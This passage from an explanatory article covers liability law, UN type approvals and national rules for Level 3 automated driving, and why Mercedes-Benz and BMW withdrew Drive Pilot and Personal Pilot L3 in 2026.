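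Suppose a car under Drive Pilot hits another car from behind without having issued a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over. The keeper's insurer pays the victim. The driver was reading an email, which the law allowed, and can probably escape liability by showing from the car's records that the system was on and had issued no transition demand. If it had issued one and the driver had kept reading, the driver would be liable too. The victim is compensated either way, without having to find out whether a person or the software made the mistake.

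The manufacturer is liable if the product was defective. In practice, the insurer usually pays first and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. The German Bundestag notes that such claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and the insurer has limited access to the system's data. The log required by the UN regulation does not necessarily show why the system failed to brake.

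For automated driving, the law also doubles the maximum liability for personal injury, to 10 million euros. The research service expects more of the cost to pass from keepers and insurers to manufacturers over time. A new EU directive supports that expectation, since it expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. So the claim about Mercedes-Benz may describe how liability will change, but it was wrong about the law under which Drive Pilot went on sale.

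### Why both companies began with traffic jams

The day after the German announcement, system-safety specialist Peter Ladkin asked on a mailing list where anyone would use Drive Pilot, since the only 60 km/h limits on German motorways were in the narrow lanes past roadworks. Philip Koopman (2021), an American researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, replied in *Mercedes and Autonomous Driving* that the regulation's supporters had congestion in mind. By their argument, drivers in free-flowing traffic would be in too much of a hurry to let the car continue at 60 km/h, but in a jam speeds are low and there is less chance of something happening too suddenly for the car to react. Koopman said he was summarizing this argument, not necessarily endorsing it. He saw such systems as "baby steps" towards highly automated vehicles, and Honda's fleet of at most 100 cars as a pilot.

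The limits on both systems fit this reading. Because of them, customers paid thousands of euros, or leased an 11-million-yen car, for a function that worked only in heavy traffic. Reuters (2021) reported that the KBA had not yet decided whether to allow 130 km/h or automated overtaking.

| | Honda Legend (Traffic Jam Pilot) | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, as first approved |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Japan's Road Vehicle Act | UN Regulation No. 157, original version |
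| Speed | Starts below about 30 km/h, runs up to about 50 km/h | Up to 60 km/h |
| Roads | Congested Japanese expressways, with some stretches excluded | 13,191 km of German motorway, in dense traffic |
| Number of cars | At most 100, all leased | Not public |
| Validity abroad | None automatically | Other parties that apply the regulation must accept the approval, but their traffic law decides whether drivers may use the system |

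## Which approvals and national rules followed, and why did Mercedes-Benz stop offering Drive Pilot?

Only Mercedes-Benz and BMW went on to sell Level 3 cars in Germany, and both dropped the option from their flagship saloons in 2026. No production car has used the full 130 km/h that the amended regulation allows. The fastest system was an updated Drive Pilot, which the KBA approved for 95 km/h in December 2024.

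### The later approvals

| System | Date | Where | Top speed | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot, US version | State approvals in January and June 2023 | Nevada and California | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Heavy traffic, daytime, selected freeways |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | On sale from spring 2024 | Germany | 60 km/h | Works in the dark, but not in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C |
| Drive Pilot, updated version | Approval announced on 17 December 2024 | Germany | 95 km/h | Daylight, good weather, right-hand lane, a vehicle ahead |

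State motor vehicle departments granted the two American approvals, which lie outside the UN system. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*, Honda was the only carmaker worldwide besides Mercedes-Benz with a Level 3 production car on the road in 2025.

BMW announced Personal Pilot L3 for the 7 Series in November 2023. BMW presumably had it approved under Regulation No. 157, since its 60 km/h limit matches the regulation's original version. At that speed, the system also did not need the longer detection range or automatic lane change that faster systems need. BMW Group stressed that the system worked very reliably in the dark, whereas Drive Pilot's conditions ruled out use in the dark. Personal Pilot L3 depended on online services valid for two years, so the purchase price did not cover the function for the life of the car.

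The approval for the 95 km/h version of Drive Pilot extended the existing type approval, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced that the price would stay at 5,950 euros and that owners of cars already built would get the update free. heise online's *Mercedes is allowed to drive up to 95 km/h (Level 3)* reported that the cars needed new software but no new hardware.

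Above 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, and the approval implies that the KBA was satisfied the system could do this. Keeping the system to the right-hand lane would have made the task easier, because the hard shoulder is normally right beside that lane.

The same restriction made the system slower in practice than its top speed. Heavy trucks, which are limited to 80 km/h, fill the right-hand lane of German motorways. Drive Pilot needed a vehicle ahead and could not change lanes to overtake, so its driver would often have been stuck behind a truck. A 100 km journey takes 75 minutes at 80 km/h and 46 minutes at 130 km/h, the recommended speed on unrestricted stretches. The driver would therefore have arrived about half an hour later, but could read or watch a film on the way.

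### Why the approval did not open other countries' roads

The KBA's approval did not change other countries' traffic laws. Some of the laws that permit Level 3 driving came late, and they divide responsibility differently.

France has permitted Level 3 driving since September 2022. While the system drives within its approved conditions, the driver is not criminally responsible for how the car behaves, and the manufacturer can be criminally liable for injuries if it was at fault. Switzerland has let drivers hand over control to an approved motorway system since 1 March 2025, under an ordinance. They may take their hands off the wheel and need not watch the traffic constantly, but must be ready to take over. The Czech Republic's changes to its road traffic law took effect on 1 January 2026. Mercedes-Benz presented an S-Class without Drive Pilot that same month.

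Britain applies the UN regulation, but under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 a car needs a separate national authorisation before it counts as self-driving. The person at the wheel, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", then has immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. The government plans to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

Japan's law, the oldest of these, is closer to Germany's than to Britain's or France's, because the person using the system remains the driver.

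Drive Pilot "was only legal to use in Germany in Europe", according to *Mercedes drive pilot level 3 scrapped*, techyes.pages.dev's unofficial copy of a report by The Verge. That may be right about Drive Pilot, but France had by then allowed Level 3 driving in general for more than three years. Besides a law that permits such driving, a manufacturer needs an assessment of its system against local traffic rules, and Drive Pilot also needed a high-definition map of every road it used. Each new country therefore meant more work, and a carmaker had to recover the cost from the few buyers of an expensive option.

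### The 2026 proposals on consultation

An authority in one country can at present approve a system for use in another without asking that country how it reads the regulation. In July 2026 OICA, the carmakers' association, and CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, proposed a procedure for this. GRVA adopted an amended version at its session of 14 to 18 September, GlobalAutoRegs records. As proposed, it would work as follows:

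1. The manufacturer tells the authority how the system identifies the traffic rules of each territory, what testing it has done for that territory, and whom to contact.
2. At least 30 days before granting the approval, the authority informs and consults its counterparts in the countries where the system will operate.
3. Those authorities have 30 days to comment on how the regulation should be interpreted.
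4. If they disagree, the dispute procedure of the 1958 agreement applies.

This lets the receiving countries raise concerns but apparently gives them no veto, and it doesn't change their traffic laws. The benefit would be that disagreements come up before the cars are on the road. That may be why the industry itself asked for an extra step, since a manufacturer can plan around a month's delay more easily than around an authority that objects after the launch.

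Britain and Germany put forward a second proposal at the same session. It would change the rules for checking whether a manufacturer's safety management system still complies, to match those in UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 systems. The check would apply when an authority extends an existing approval, as the KBA did for Drive Pilot in 2024. GRVA sent both texts to WP.29 for a vote in March 2027. They would amend both the original version of Regulation No. 157 and the 01 series.

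### How Mercedes-Benz withdrew Drive Pilot

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz confirmed that the revised S-Class, due on 29 January, would not have Drive Pilot. According to EVMagz, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that continuing was not justified given the high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. EVMagz expected the revised EQS to lose the system as well, and in November a Chinese report, 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), said that it had. These accounts describe a commercial decision, and none mentions a safety defect or the KBA withdrawing its approval.

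The replacement is MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes-Benz calls "Level 2++", a label that is not part of the SAE scale. The system steers, changes lanes and handles city junctions, but the driver must watch throughout and stays responsible.

At first the company presented the change as a pause. In February it told WardsAuto that it was moving engineers to a future Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and to a Level 4 system, which needs no driver within set conditions. A spokesman said the technical foundation was in place. The sensors and central computer of MB.Drive Assist Pro could carry over, and the main additions would be backup systems for steering, braking and power. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, Level 3 would almost certainly not return in this generation of the car.

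By November the plan seems to have changed again. Jörg Burzer, the chief technology officer, told the American magazine Road & Track at a media roundtable that a company entering the market too early may still have to work out what customers want, according to IT之家's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶太超前,当下专心搞L2未来直接上L4* (2026). 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前,将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026) reports that Mercedes-Benz now intends to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4, which Burzer expects in series production only after 2030.

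The change of course is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of headlines suggests, because these reports are second-hand and seem to come from the same conversation. Burzer's quoted remark is about timing and customers, and does not itself rule out another Level 3 system. The reports also describe Drive Pilot as limited to 64 km/h, which was true in the United States but not in Germany.

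The expected date for Level 4 has also moved. *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S.* (Jones, 2024) reported that Markus Schäfer, then the technology chief, expected it to reach consumers by 2030. If Burzer's estimate holds, Mercedes-Benz will go several years without a car in which a private owner may lawfully stop watching the road.

BMW made the same decision within weeks. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) relayed a report on 23 February that Personal Pilot L3 would end with the 7 Series facelift in late April, because the technology was expensive and drivers could use it in only a few situations. According to BMWBlog, BMW confirmed this in March at a question session after its annual conference. Carscoops reported that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, was also pulling back from Level 3.

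### Which explanation carries most weight?

According to heise online, few customers, even in the luxury class, were willing to pay for Drive Pilot's modest abilities. Price alone is a weak explanation, because the option cost 5,950 euros, about 5% of the 121,356-euro starting price of the revised S-Class, and most people who spend that much on a car could have afforded it. BMW's similarly priced option did not sell well either. BMWBlog gives its price as 5,110 euros, and TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) gives it as 6,000.

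The cost to the manufacturer matters more. A Level 3 car needs backups for steering, brakes and power supply because it can't rely on an attentive driver as a Level 2 car does. Developing a Level 3 system and getting it approved also costs about the same however many are sold, and the S-Class, the EQS and the 7 Series are not high-volume cars.

National law was an obstacle in the United States, and Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that state-by-state certification there was one of its reasons for stopping. The law explains much less in Germany, where Level 3 driving was already legal, the system covered the motorway network, and its top speed had risen to 95 km/h. If demand was weak even there, access to more countries would have brought in more customers without making the product more useful to each of them.

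The most convincing remaining reason on the customer's side is that Drive Pilot worked only in narrow conditions. It was unavailable at night, in rain, in roadworks and without a vehicle ahead. In a German winter, a commuter who leaves and returns in the dark might not have been able to use it on working days at all. TechInsights adds that BMW had managed the handover problem but not solved it. A driver who may have to take over within seconds can't sleep and may not get far with serious work, so the time Level 3 frees up is less useful than it first appears.

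Level 3 systems also compared poorly with newer Level 2 systems. BMW's Motorway Assistant lets the driver take both hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, at a fraction of what Personal Pilot L3 cost, according to S&P Global Mobility (2026). Mercedes-Benz plans to launch a hands-free motorway system in the United States in spring 2027 that will run at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) and overtake by itself, according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. The carmakers concluded that more people would pay for help at full motorway speed, even if they had to watch the road, than for free time in the slow lane on a dry day.

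In January 2026 GRVA endorsed changes to the Level 2 regulation that allow hands-off driving on motorways and let the car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The changes take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Dickmann (2026). CBT News reported that Mercedes-Benz planned to launch its urban system in Stuttgart and Munich by the end of 2026 and in the rest of Germany in early 2027.

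The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, objects to this shift. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that people pay less attention as a system becomes more capable, and that a camera can check where a driver is looking but not whether they are thinking about the road. The driver still remains fully responsible in law. On this argument, Level 2++ requires drivers to supervise a machine that rarely fails, which people are bad at. Level 3 was meant to remove that task. Its withdrawal may therefore leave drivers with more automation and a harder job, though nobody yet knows whether that causes more crashes with these new systems.

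### Sales, use and crashes

Mercedes-Benz has not published how many customers bought Drive Pilot or how far they drove with it. The only hard figure comes from California, where Jones found through a records request to the state's motor vehicle department that 65 equipped cars were available for sale by 11 April 2024 and that one had since been sold. Sales had begun only months earlier, and the system cost 2,500 dollars a year there, so this figure is a poor guide to the total. It is consistent with the company's account of weak demand.

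The only safety statement comes from Mercedes-Benz, which said in September 2023 that Drive Pilot had had no accidents in over a year of use by German customers, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Mercedes benz drive pilot autonomous level 3 test*, another unofficial copy of a Verge article. The claim is hard to interpret without the distance driven. N kilometres without a crash rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 3/N per kilometre. A million crash-free kilometres would still be compatible with one crash every 333,000 km, which would be a poor record. Independent European figures may never appear because, as ETSC points out, the EU has no central agency that monitors crashes with assisted or automated driving, whereas American manufacturers must report them to the federal road safety agency.

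### The new regulation for automated driving systems

The kind of Level 4 car Mercedes-Benz now has in mind would not fit Regulation No. 157, which assumes a driver who can take over. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted a broader rule, UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, including designs without a steering wheel or pedals. Regulation No. 157 sets many of its requirements as numbers. The new rule relies less on fixed tests with a pass mark and more on an audited safety management system, the manufacturer's safety case and reports from cars in service, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). WP.29 also adopted a parallel global technical regulation under a separate 1998 agreement, which includes countries such as the United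 States that do not use UN type approval. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which seems early for the type-approval regulation, given that No. 157 took seven months. The new regulation does not replace No. 157, which GRVA was still amending in September 2026. A carmaker that wanted to try Level 3 on motorways again could presumably use either one.
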